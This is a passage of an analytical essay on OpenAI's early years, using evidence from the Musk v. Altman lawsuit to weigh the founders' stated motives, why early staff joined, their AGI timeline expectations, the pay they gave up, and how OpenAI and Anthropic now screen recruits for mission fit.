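The founders' private messages are better evidence than anything the same people have said since 2024. The founders wrote them years before they had a lawsuit to win, and parts of the messages embarrass them. But litigants chose which messages became famous. For *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, Heath (2026) read thousands of pages of unsealed evidence, while public discussion has centred on a few dozen emails.

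Both sides have also quoted selectively. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the company's first public answer to the suit, quotes Sutskever's remark that it was fine not to share the science, and Musk's reply, "Yup", to show that Musk had never expected open release. The main text leaves out the clause about recruitment that comes next. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting an "essentially philanthropic" endeavour, but in the full notes he is asking how to turn the nonprofit into an essentially philanthropic company. OpenAI published those notes with good reason, but it also runs a page of "facts and key events" that attributes Musk's behaviour to jealousy. By the time OpenAI complained that Musk had taken entries from Brockman's private journal out of context, the judge had already read them as suggesting an intent to deceive, The Next Web reported.

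Small errors in these records can change how a message reads. OpenAI's commentary attributes the message about Musk's 50% to 60% to Zilis, who worked for Musk. The LessWrong compilation attributes it to Brockman, and the flow of the conversation supports that. If Zilis had written it, it would be close to an admission by Musk's side rather than a report by the other party to the negotiation. OpenAI's copy of the September exchange also gives all the replies the same time, 2:17 PM, so Altman seems to answer at once, but in the court copy he answers the next morning.

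Some redactions hide very little. In December 2018 Musk wrote that humanity's future was in the hands of someone whose name OpenAI blacked out, and court papers later showed that the name was "Demis". The long black bar after Brockman's line about a government project may hide more, and we don't know why he expected one. The founders also discussed sensitive subjects by phone or in meetings. One reader of the compilation thought that people in such positions do this to avoid a paper trail, and that the emails show them improvising. Another replied that short emails are poor evidence that the founders didn't talk at length elsewhere. We can't tell from the emails which reader is right.

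A more serious limit is that nearly every message was written by Musk, sent to him or copied to him. He was the main donor and he feared Google, so anyone who wanted his money had a reason to write about beating Google and keeping the moral high ground. Altman had blogged about his fear of superhuman AI before he proposed the laboratory to Musk, which is some evidence that this fear was sincere, but there is no similar evidence for Altman's fear of Google.

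The trial didn't resolve these questions. The judge said in court that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* records that in May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed his claims on that ground.

The founders now tell the story with different emphases. In the anniversary post that OpenAI published in December 2025, Altman wrote of "a deeply held conviction" and of work important enough to do even with a small chance of success. That matches the tone of the early emails, but he left out Google, DeepMind, Musk and the fight over control. In May 2015, building AI before Google did was the one reason he gave Musk.

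Brockman testified in 2026 that Musk's engagement "depended directly on how likely he thought it was we'd succeed" (Lopatto, 2026). In the January 2018 emails, Musk threatened to drop to near zero involvement unless things improved, which supports Brockman's account. In September 2026, Brockman recalled in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (Thompson, 2026) that he chose science over acting in ninth grade because he wanted to be the best in the world at something and thought he could make the most difference in science.

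The "15 nerds" of Altman's post hardly appear in the correspondence. OpenAI had 55 employees by July 2017, but Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Zilis wrote almost all of the released messages, and they mention the rest of the staff mainly when reporting their views. In January 2018 Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had many concerns about a plan to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency. That April Zilis passed on news from Altman that the game-playing software was improving very fast, and that this had made people inside OpenAI worry AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

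## What did the rest of the early staff believe?

The founders' emails are mostly about who should control AGI and how to build it before Google. An employee didn't need a view on either. An engineer who thought AGI was possible and wanted to work on it with good colleagues had accepted only the first of the five premises in the build-first argument. The evidence on whether staff accepted the other four consists of what some employees said about themselves, an annual staff vote, and one insider's estimate of why people had joined.

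### Why people joined

Amodei joined OpenAI in July 2016, a few months after it started. A year later, Robert Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (2017). Amodei said he had joined because OpenAI had many talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ordinary AI research. He said that a large fraction of the staff, though "not everyone", thought in terms of eventually reaching AGI. He also said that a significant fraction were interested in safety work or at least supported it, but disagreed about how much anyone could usefully do so early. The safety team at the time was Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person due to start within weeks.

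Amodei saw no reason in principle why an AGI couldn't destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough, but he disagreed with people at the former Singularity Institute who thought this was the default outcome. He guessed that there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as AGI got closer. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm and said he wasn't trying to slow AI down.

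Amodei also seemed untroubled by DeepMind. He said the two labs had similar views of AI and a similar focus on safety, and he and Christiano had written a paper with DeepMind researchers. That same year, the founders feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship. Some of what Amodei said may have been tact, since he was unlikely to accuse a partner of that on a podcast. Still, people don't usually write papers with a lab they expect to create a dictatorship, so at least part of the staff probably didn't share the founders' fear.

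Tom Brown, one of the first 20 employees, was drawn to OpenAI by the prospect of AGI. In September 2026 he recalled that friends had told him in 2014 that human-level AI might arrive within 50 years, according to IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Brown's career* (2026). This sounded crazy to him, but he thought it would be the most important event in human history if it happened. He began teaching himself about AI. When OpenAI started about a year later, he knew some of the people involved and asked whether he could help. In recalling this, he didn't mention a rival that OpenAI needed to beat.

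Catherine Olsson joined for more ordinary reasons. In the interview *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she said that her doctorate in computational neuroscience had been solitary and slow, and that she expected to end up doing data science at a company she didn't care about. Then she wrote to Brockman, whom she knew slightly from MIT, and learned that he was hiring software engineers. Machine learning was on the rise, and she thought it was a good time to get into it "just for ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". She was also curious to work where people discussed AI's long-term effects, because some of her friends worried about them, and she preferred an employer that had humanity's benefit in mind.

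After joining, she got the impression that not many people were thinking "extremely seriously about the long term", which made her pay more attention to it herself. She may have meant people at OpenAI or people in general. By the time of the interview, she had left for Google.

Daniel Ziegler, who took part in the same interview, came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Some of its members prioritize risks from AI. He took leave from his doctorate at Stanford after two weeks, spent about six weeks preparing for OpenAI's interview, and got offers from OpenAI and the former Singularity Institute. He chose OpenAI because he thought its safety team, by then six people, had the most promising approach.

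Ziegler expected strong economic and strategic incentives to deploy powerful systems, and worried that nobody would know how to specify what those systems should do. This is close to the premise that nobody can stop AGI. But he wanted OpenAI to offer a research programme he could help with, and nothing he said in the interview implies that he cared which laboratory reached AGI first.

Two others joined in 2019. Cullen O'Keefe, who had led effective altruism groups at Harvard, started on the policy team that August. In January 2020 he introduced himself on the movement's online forum and said he had been thinking about, among other subjects, how to make sure AGI benefits everyone. Chelsea Voss, posting as chelseavoss (2023), recalled joining as an engineer to work directly on alignment. Voss had earlier been "a young rationalist", a member of the community around LessWrong. Voss wrote the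 post on 21 November 2023, during the crisis over the board's dismissal of Altman, mainly to say that Altman and Brockman had earned Voss's trust.

In October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, the developer of an AI speech program called Tortoise published *I've joined OpenAI*. The post lists the attractions of the job, including working closely with leading researchers, using a favourite programming tool, and building systems that "don't do ads, recommendations or classification". Most people who heard the news had rolled their eyes because they thought OpenAI wasn't open. The post defends the company by listing what Tortoise owed to OpenAI's published work.

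That remark about ads is the closest any of these seven people come to expressing distrust of large technology companies. None of them cites the reason Altman gave in his first email to Musk, that someone other than Google should build AI first. Seven people can't represent hundreds, but if fear of Google had been common among the staff, it would be odd for none of them to mention it.

### When the staff expected AGI

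OpenAI's employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive, according to *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World* (Hao, 2020) in MIT Technology Review. Half of them thought it likely within 15 years, by about 2035. Their estimates differed widely, and they mostly saw the vote as a fun way to bond.

Other AI researchers expected AGI to take much longer. In autumn 2019, *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2018. About 20% responded, and 296 gave usable forecasts. Together they put a 50% chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2060. The survey defined this as machines doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is close to the Charter's idea of AGI. A similar survey in 2016 had produced a date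 of 2058.

The two results are about 25 years apart, but they don't measure quite the same thing. If employees took "likely" to mean a better than even chance, the typical employee's 50% date was around 2035, which can be compared directly with 2060. If they meant something stronger, their 50% date was earlier and the gap was wider.

The wording of such questions also has a large effect. Zhang and colleagues asked some researchers how many years it would take for human-level AI to reach a given probability, and others how probable it would be after a given number of years. The first wording produced timelines 57% shorter than the second. The overall forecast was 41 years, so if the two wordings fell about equally far on either side of it, the first alone would give roughly 25 years. That is still ten years longer than OpenAI's staff expected, so wording probably explains only part of the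 gap.

Self-selection probably explains much of the rest, since someone who thinks AGI is fifty years off has less reason to join a lab set up to build it. Employees also saw some evidence early. Brown said that 2019 research on how a model's ability depends on its size, data and computing power cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about 50 years to under ten. Outside opinion later moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median researcher gave a 50% chance of such AI by 2047.

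Employees who expected AGI soon did not necessarily fear it. OpenAI's vote was about dates, so an employee who expected a catastrophe in 2035 would have voted the same way as one who expected a golden age that year. In the 2019 survey, the median researcher put a 2% probability on an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and 20% on an extremely good one.

### One employee's estimate

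The most detailed account of the staff's motives is *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which Jacob Hilton, an employee, posted on LessWrong in August 2022 for readers worried about AI risk. He thought only a minority of employees had joined mainly to reduce existential risk from AI, while a considerably larger group had joined mainly to reduce risks of some kind or because of the Charter's other principles about benefiting people. Existential risk mattered more to people who had joined for safety roles, and some employees began to care about it only after they joined.

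Hilton called these "strong impressions" and said he had no survey data. His two groups probably overlap, since anyone who wants to reduce existential risk also wants to reduce risk of some kind. He didn't say whether the larger group was a majority, so his account leaves open whether most people came for the mission or for the research, the colleagues or the pay.

He also gave a rough headcount of the researchers, who made up about half the company. About 100 worked on capabilities (making AI systems more able), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. About a fifth of the researchers, or a tenth of the company, therefore worked on alignment, compared with two people out of 55 in 2017.

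Several readers thought even 30 was too high. One put the figure at about ten full-time researchers, objecting that Hilton had counted projects such as WebGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to look things up on the web. Hilton regarded WebGPT as alignment research, but the reader thought it mainly made AI more capable and was one of OpenAI's more harmful projects.

This became an argument about motives. The same reader had found OpenAI's staff easier to predict by assuming they wanted to do "cool capability things", sometimes with "a thin safety veneer on top". Another critic accused OpenAI of giving only lip service to alignment. He said he would withdraw the charge if a team had seriously asked whether its project would reduce the chance of extinction, and if it would have dropped the project had the answer been no.

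Someone who had talked with the WebGPT team early on replied that its members had wondered about the risks. He had told them the case for worry seemed very weak, and he believed the project probably wouldn't have gone ahead if the case had been stronger. The critic accepted this and revised his comment. He had said in advance what evidence about motives would change his mind, which is unusual in these debates. But the evidence was one person's recollection of one team, which that person had helped to reassure.

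Hilton thought capabilities researchers had widely varied views. Some expected AGI to be far off and were sceptical of trying to reduce its risks now. Some supported safety work but thought it outside their expertise, and others looked for ways to help. Hilton himself thought OpenAI should focus more on alignment. He guessed that he would slow down its capabilities research rather than speed it up if forced to choose, but he was very unsure.

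Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reviewed a draft of the post, which is a good reason to discount what it says in the leaders' favour, such as that they cared about existential risk. Its claim that most employees had joined for some other reason is more believable, because it was unwelcome to LessWrong's readers and it is hard to see why the leaders would have wanted them to hear it.

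Hilton has since revised his account twice. In May 2024, more than a year after leaving, he thought that his individual points had been true when he wrote them, except his claims that OpenAI's leaders cared about existential risk and that disagreements about the company's strategy were largely about facts. He also thought he had perhaps overstated how good a place OpenAI was to work on reducing existential risk. In March 2026 he added that he no longer held many of the post's opinions and that many of its claims about OpenAI were no longer true. He warned that the company and its leaders had "a strong tendency to make misleading statements".

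These revisions mostly concern the leaders and what OpenAI later became. In the March note, Hilton still roughly endorsed his 2024 judgement of what had been accurate at the time, though his views had become somewhat more negative. He has not specifically withdrawn his description of why employees joined or of what researchers working on capabilities thought.

Hilton's estimate may still be a poor guide to OpenAI's first few years. A group of employees left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. According to one reader of *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, many people, engineers as well as safety researchers, had worked at OpenAI because they cared about safety, and a substantial number of talented people left with Amodei. If so, existential risk could have motivated a larger share of the staff in 2019 than when Hilton wrote.

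By then, some researchers outside OpenAI also feared a catastrophe. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers who work on language and AI, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 57% thought that recent research had brought AGI significantly closer.

### The arguments employees heard

When a reader of Hilton's post asked why people who feared AI would go on building it, a former employee described arguments that were common at OpenAI. Many people there and elsewhere thought better hardware and progress at other labs largely determined when risky AI would arrive. They believed that who built it, and how, mattered much more than whether OpenAI brought the date forward. They also tended to think alignment was less difficult than OpenAI's critics did, to worry more about conflict between countries, and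 to doubt that researchers could do much useful safety work so far in advance. So several of the founders' premises did circulate among the staff, at least as answers to the charge that OpenAI was speeding up a dangerous technology.

Another early argument concerned "hardware overhang". Computer chips get cheaper whether or not AI research advances. If the research is slow, there will be plenty of spare computing power by the time people discover how to build powerful AI, and they could then scale it up very suddenly. If they build it earlier, it will be expensive, and progress from then on will be slower. Yudkowsky had also worried about cheap hardware in 2001, though mainly because it would let careless teams build AI by brute force.

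The former employee thought the overhang effect had been real. He guessed it did more good than all the extra direct safety work people would have done if AI had developed more slowly. But he thought other downsides of moving faster outweighed this benefit, including the lost time for the safety community to grow. He added that many safety-minded colleagues had objected to decisions that sped up AI, and that OpenAI was also driven by a desire to have an impact and to get the short-term benefits of AI.

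### Who speaks, and who doesn't

These accounts can show that a motive or an argument was present at OpenAI, but not how common it was. Four of the seven people who explained why they joined worked on safety, alignment or policy. Three of the seven spoke on a podcast that encourages its listeners to take up such work, and a fourth wrote on a forum for effective altruists. Very few of the accounts come from the 100 or so capabilities researchers, the largest group in Hilton's headcount. Someone who took the job because it was interesting and well paid has little reason to say so in public, so Olsson's candour is more informative than another statement of concern for humanity.

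The date of an account also matters, because people's memories of why they did something tend to fit what they did next. Amodei gave his reasons a year after joining, when he had no rival company to justify. Brown's account could still be true, but he gave it ten years after joining, as an Anthropic executive, at a public event with the US commerce secretary.

Some people who could have corrected this account felt unable to. Many of Hao's interviewees insisted on anonymity because they weren't authorised to talk or feared retaliation. One reader of Hilton's post pointed out that some former employees had signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI, so the shortage of public complaints from them was weak evidence that they had no complaints.

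Insiders can count their colleagues more reliably than they can report what those colleagues believe, but even the counts depend on definitions. Fortune (2024) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left in recent months. Disagreement over who counts as a safety researcher had already reduced Hilton's count from 30 to about ten, and it could change Kokotajlo's fraction too.

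Accounts by later employees reveal little about the early years. According to Fortune (2024), earlier employees had come from AI research or safety circles, while the hundreds who joined after ChatGPT's release often came from product, sales and marketing. Calvin French-Owen called his 2025 memoir, *Reflections on OpenAI*, "my little window" into a big place. He recalls the company growing from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a single year, by the end of which he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues.

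Nobody appears to have published a survey asking staff at OpenAI or any other AI laboratory why they joined. The closest later study is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which compared safety researchers with academics and engineers but did not single out laboratory staff. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.86 on the claim that AGI is too far away to worry about, while the other two groups averaged about 3. If the gap inside OpenAI was similar, the safety researchers who gave most of the interviews were a poor guide to what their colleagues believed.

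## How did the mission help to hire people, and what did it cost them?

The job offers that a few of OpenAI's first researchers turned down are on record. This is useful evidence because people can easily misdescribe why they took a job. The founders discussed the offers in recruiting emails, where they used the mission to attract people and also seem to have believed in it.

### The launch text

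Altman was thinking about recruitment from the start. In June 2015 he told Musk that even if Musk had no time, his public support would probably be "really helpful for recruiting". On 22 November Brockman sent Musk a draft of the post announcing the laboratory. Brockman thought the message most needed to appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire".

Musk wanted a post for the general public, with a link to a longer version for recruits. He also wanted OpenAI to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't give.

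On 8 December, three days before the launch, Musk sent Altman some opening paragraphs. "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent," he wrote, adding that he wasn't sure Brockman understood this. In his draft, he described a nonprofit that would spread AI as widely as possible. He warned that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer", but hoped the goal and structure would matter more to the best researchers. Altman sent back a revision an hour later, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He rewrote the paragraph about OpenAI's philosophy and kept the one about pay word for word.

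Warning applicants that a job pays badly can help an employer recruit, because it puts off people who care mostly about money and lets everyone else know that their future colleagues will have accepted the same terms. Musk's email makes the launch text weak evidence of what the founders believed, because he wrote the text for people he wanted to hire. But the email doesn't show that he disbelieved what he wrote, since an employer with a sincere purpose will advertise it too.

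### DeepMind's counteroffers

On the morning of the launch, Altman told Musk he had just heard that DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day to try to kill the project. DeepMind's people were already cornering recruits at NIPS, a machine-learning conference. Altman asked whether Musk objected to raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. He thought the recruits were "all motivated by the mission here", but he also thought a raise would show them that OpenAI meant to take care of them.

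About an hour later Altman reported that everyone felt great and was saying things like "bring on the deepmind offers", since DeepMind unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. That afternoon Musk wrote to the new team that their rivals had far more people and money, but that "we have right on our side and that counts for a lot". He called recruitment their most important consideration and suggested looking for brilliant people who hadn't finished their degrees, because it was better for them to join before they made a breakthrough. Such people would probably also have had fewer offers from Google.

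OpenAI originally offered each member of the founding team $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, it raised everyone's salary by $100,000, or 57%. In return, it asked each person to promise to ignore all counteroffers.

Altman had no reason to flatter the staff in a private message to Musk, so he probably thought the mission motivated them. But he wasn't willing to rely on it when DeepMind was about to offer them more. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the researchers who received late offers, later called the amount "borderline crazy".

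### What the first recruits turned down

On 21 February 2016 Brockman emailed Musk to ask for guidance on pay, because OpenAI was making its first full-time offers since the launch. He explained what OpenAI was paying and listed what several researchers could earn elsewhere.

Members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year and received stock equal to 0.25% of Y Combinator's holdings in new start-ups. New recruits would get a salary of $175,000 and a target yearly bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in Y Combinator or in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The bonus depended on a performance review and could be zero or well above the target.

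The stock makes the comparison harder. Brockman assumed that nobody could sell it for eight years, and he took 20% off its value for each of those years. On that basis, a $125,000 bonus bought a 0.12% share that would eventually be worth about $750,000. If the founding team's 0.25% was a share of the same thing, it was worth about $260,000 a year at the time. This figure is rough, and it is based on a valuation by Brockman, OpenAI's own chief technology officer.

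| Researcher | Pay elsewhere | Cash pay at OpenAI | Yearly gap in cash | Yearly gap if the stock is worth $260,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Schulman | $250,000 (DeepMind) | $275,000 | None | None |
| Ian Goodfellow | $765,000 (Google) | $275,000 | $490,000 | $230,000 |
| Andrew Tulloch | $800,000 (Facebook) | $300,000, with bonus | $500,000 | $500,000, since stock would replace the bonus |
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million (Facebook) | $275,000 | $975,000 | $715,000 |

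The pay people gave up ranged from nothing to nearly $1 million a year. Schulman's offer from DeepMind was $75,000 above OpenAI's original salary but $25,000 below OpenAI's salary after the raise. He thought he could easily have negotiated DeepMind's offer up to $300,000, but Y Combinator stock would probably have made up that difference.

Zaremba's figure is the least certain, because Facebook made the offer only verbally. Goodfellow and Tulloch hadn't yet joined, so their rows show what OpenAI was asking them to give up. Goodfellow's package at Google was $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. OpenAI would have raised his cash pay but, if its stock offer was worth $260,000 a year, cut his total pay by about 30%.

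Tulloch was "very close to saying yes" but worried about the pay cut. Brockman asked Musk whether OpenAI should refuse to negotiate and tell Tulloch to join only if he was excited enough to accept the lower pay, perhaps adding that others had given up more.

Musk rejected it. "Let's go higher," he replied that night. He said OpenAI would either get the best people in the world or "get whipped by Deepmind", and that it was fine if they later had to revisit existing staff's pay. He was so worried about losing to DeepMind that he gave up the one test of commitment that would have cost recruits money.

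### What OpenAI paid in 2016

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had to publish its tax filing, which shows that Sutskever earned more than $1.9 million in 2016 and Goodfellow more than $800,000. Metz (2018) reported these figures, which include signing bonuses, for The New York Times in *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations*.

Siviq, a website with data from the filing, lists Schulman's base salary as $275,000, which matches Brockman's email. It lists Brockman's as $175,000, the amount in the original offers, though he later acquired a large stake in the company. Sutskever had a base salary of $900,000 and total pay of $1,912,282.

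Goodfellow earned $819,862 in total, of which about $208,000 was base salary. That is about nine months' pay at $275,000 a year, which fits his March start. In those nine months he earned more than his yearly package at Google, mostly through one or more payments on top of his salary. This closed the $490,000 gap in Brockman's email, at least for the first year.

OpenAI employed 52 people in its first year and, according to Metz, spent more than $7 million on their salaries and benefits. Sutskever, Goodfellow and the Berkeley robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel together earned nearly $3.2 million, or up to 45% of that total. The mission may have let OpenAI hire most of its staff cheaply, but its top researchers were still expensive.

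Sutskever's salary may have helped OpenAI hire other people who were willing to accept less. Chris Nicholson, who ran an AI start-up, told Metz that a company that hires a star is also hiring everyone the star attracts.

Even Sutskever may have made a sacrifice. He told Metz that he had turned down offers for "multiple times the dollar amount" he accepted. If the amount he accepted was his full 2016 pay, the rejected offers were at least $3.8 million, and he gave up at least $1.9 million a year, twice what Zaremba gave up. But no letter confirms this, and Sutskever was speaking publicly about his own employer.

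Some of the most famous recruits didn't stay long. Goodfellow went back to Google after 11 months. Abbeel and two others left to start a robotics company, and Andrej Karpathy went to Tesla. They may all have believed in the mission and still preferred to do something else. But a recruit who gives up $500,000 a year and leaves within a year sacrifices about as much in total as someone who gives up $100,000 a year and stays for five.

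### What a pay gap reveals

A person will normally take a job only if this condition holds:

**pay + value of the mission + other benefits ≥ best outside offer**

"Other benefits" means everything else that makes the job better than the alternative, such as colleagues, freedom to publish, or the hope of earning more later. Subtracting pay from both sides shows that the mission and the other benefits must together be worth at least the pay gap.

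Judging by the cash figures, the two were worth at least $975,000 a year to Zaremba, if Facebook's offer was firm. We can't tell how much of that was due to the mission. A researcher who didn't care about humanity's future might have given up the same amount to work with Sutskever, become famous, or join a successful laboratory at the start. OpenAI encouraged people to hope for future rewards by promising to take care of them as it succeeded. Sutskever had also told Musk that publishing research helped with recruitment, which suggests that recruits valued being able to publish.

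Schulman, by contrast, gave up little or nothing, so we can infer almost nothing from his choice about how much he valued the mission. He might have accepted half the salary, but nobody asked him to. How much the early staff gave up depended mainly on how much other companies wanted them, so it is a poor way to rank them by devotion.

In 2005 the economists Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, worked out how an employer should pay people who care about its purpose. In their model a worker chooses how much effort, *e*, to put into a project, which then succeeds with probability *e*. The effort reduces the worker's gain by *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus, *b*, and a worker who shares the employer's mission also gets satisfaction worth *m*. Leaving out the fixed wage, the worker's expected gain is *e*(*b* + *m*) − *e*²/2, which is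 greatest when *e* = *b* + *m*. Satisfaction from the mission therefore raises effort as much as a bonus of the same size.

At that level of effort, the worker gains (*b* + *m*)²/2. If another job would be worth 0.18, the worker will stay only when *b* + *m* is at least 0.6. Someone who doesn't care about the mission needs a bonus of 0.6, while someone with *m* = 0.2 needs only 0.4. Both then work equally hard, so the employer gets the same effort from the believer for less money. If a rival makes the other job worth 0.32, *b* + *m* must rise to 0.8, and the believer's bonus rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

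OpenAI's pay raise in December 2015 fits this pattern. People who believed in the mission could accept less pay than others, but when DeepMind offered them more, OpenAI had to pay them more too. The model also assumes that the worker values this employer's mission above that of the alternative employer. Some staff, including Amodei, thought DeepMind was similarly focused on safety. A researcher who agreed had little reason to take a pay cut for OpenAI's mission, so presenting DeepMind as not in the right helped OpenAI recruit.

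The model assumes that employers can see which workers care about which mission. That is unrealistic for a company that is hiring, because it has to find this out, and applicants who want the job have a reason to exaggerate how much they care.

### The nonprofit as a promise to staff

Besley and Ghatak also considered why an employer with a mission might become a nonprofit. If its leaders can change the mission after people join, the employer will struggle to recruit people who care about it and may discourage existing staff. A legal form that limits profit, or a board of trustees that protects the mission, makes the employer's promise to keep it more believable.

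OpenAI's founders seem to have understood this. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the planned bylaw on releasing dangerous technology. In their launch drafts, the founders also asked recruits to accept low pay because "the goal and the structure are right".

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the federal court in Musk's lawsuit to accept a brief opposing OpenAI's plan to end the nonprofit's control over the business. They argued that the plan would violate OpenAI's mission. According to Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025), they said that executives had repeatedly stressed the importance of the nonprofit structure, that the structure had helped with recruitment, and that many people had joined because the nonprofit's mission inspired them.

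They also said that OpenAI had used nonprofit control as a recruiting tool, especially with people worried about AI safety. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that some recruits turned down Google and Anthropic because they believed the nonprofit would keep OpenAI ethical. The nonprofit structure may have been the deciding factor for these recruits, since Anthropic also offered a mission and well-paid work on AI.

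The twelve worked at OpenAI at various times between 2018 and 2024, and their lawyer argued that the change would "breach the trust of employees, donors, and other stakeholders", according to NBC San Diego's *Ex-OpenAI staffers support Musk's case against startup's effort to transform*. Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had resigned, wrote publicly that the plan was "Not what I signed up for". Besley and Ghatak's model predicts such a reaction. An employer that hires people because they agree with its mission gets more work for its money, but will find it harder to change its plans later.

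Todor Markov, one of the twelve, made the strongest accusation in a separate declaration. He wrote that OpenAI had used its Charter as "a smoke screen, something to attract and retain idealistic talent", while the document put no real check on the company's growth. His main evidence was that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it, or lose equity they had already earned. Altman denied knowing about this, but documents with his signature later came to light. Markov concluded that Altman had lied to the staff and was probably lying about the Charter too.

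That is a good reason to distrust what Altman said about the Charter in later years, but much weaker evidence for Markov's further claim that the Charter and mission were a facade "all along". A leader can write a document sincerely in 2018, find that it helps with hiring, and stop following it when it requires large sacrifices. Employees would have heard the same speeches whether the leader was sincere at first or never meant them.

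Markov had interests on both sides of the lawsuit. He worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. Most of the twelve had worked in safety, alignment or policy, so their accounts are evidence of what recruiters told people like them, but not that a typical engineer joined because of the nonprofit. Jacob Hilton, one of the twelve, had estimated in 2022 that only a minority of the staff had joined mainly to reduce existential risk.

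OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and that the mission would stay the same. It said its for-profit arm was becoming a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked, and Musk's company xAI. This reply doesn't address what OpenAI had told recruits. Someone who chose OpenAI over Anthropic because of the nonprofit would take little comfort in OpenAI adopting Anthropic's structure.

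The judge, who was deciding whether to dismiss parts of the case, refused to accept the brief. She wrote in her order that it contained factual assertions and didn't help with the legal issues, but she did not find the assertions false. The nonprofit kept control when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, so the change the twelve opposed didn't happen in the form they feared.

### Hiring when the pay is high

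By 2026, working on AGI no longer meant accepting low pay. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI is piloting a 'mission interview' for candidates* that many jobs at OpenAI had salaries above $300,000 before stock. According to a post on Blind, an anonymous site for professionals, OpenAI offered a software engineer with six years' experience $935,000 a year, made up of $385,000 in salary and $2.2 million in stock spread over four years. Another post described a $620,000 offer from Anthropic. Blind posts are hard to check, and people with unusually large offers may be more likely to write them.

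Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, found that Anthropic advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and at the initial price the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. An estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, had more than $100 million each. That was about one in nine of its 5,300 employees. These fortunes belong largely to people who joined when the shares were cheap, and new recruits will receive stock at a much higher price.

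A source told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining Anthropic for the right reasons. The company gives every candidate a "culture interview" with an employee nominated by colleagues to conduct it. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but don't follow a fixed script.

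Candidates must also describe a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. Anthropic doesn't negotiate over pay, so a candidate with a better offer elsewhere has to accept less money or turn the job down. Brockman had considered the same policy for Tulloch, but Anthropic's salaries are high enough that fewer people will lose much money because of it.

Anthropic's culture interview is older than the question about stock. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews since its first day. Two former employees told Mills that the interview didn't include the stock question in their time, but posts on Blind suggest that interviewers were asking it in 2025. Anthropic may have added the question as its shares became more valuable.

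A Chinese account gives the interview even more weight. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), the culture interviewer can come from any department, and a low score leads to rejection even if the candidate has passed every technical round. Candidates may not use AI in any of the five rounds. Interviewers ask repeatedly about past choices and give credit for well-argued criticism of Anthropic. A candidate who discusses only the everyday risks of AI products is unlikely to pass.

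OpenAI began testing its own "mission interview" in October 2026. Forlini reports that the company started with candidates for marketing and human resources, and that the interviewer comes from a different team. OpenAI wants to assess a candidate's judgement and ability to weigh trade-offs. It says there is no right answer and that it welcomes scepticism and disagreement. It is also creating a course to certify employees as interviewers.

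OpenAI had about 8,000 employees and 830 open positions at the time, and Forlini presents the interview partly as a way to apply the same standard across a large company. Amazon similarly has trained interviewers from outside the hiring team check candidates against the company's principles. Many people who joined OpenAI after ChatGPT came from business backgrounds, so starting with marketing makes some sense. But marketing staff don't decide how to train or test a model, and OpenAI hasn't yet extended the interview to the people who do.

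### Who stays and who moves

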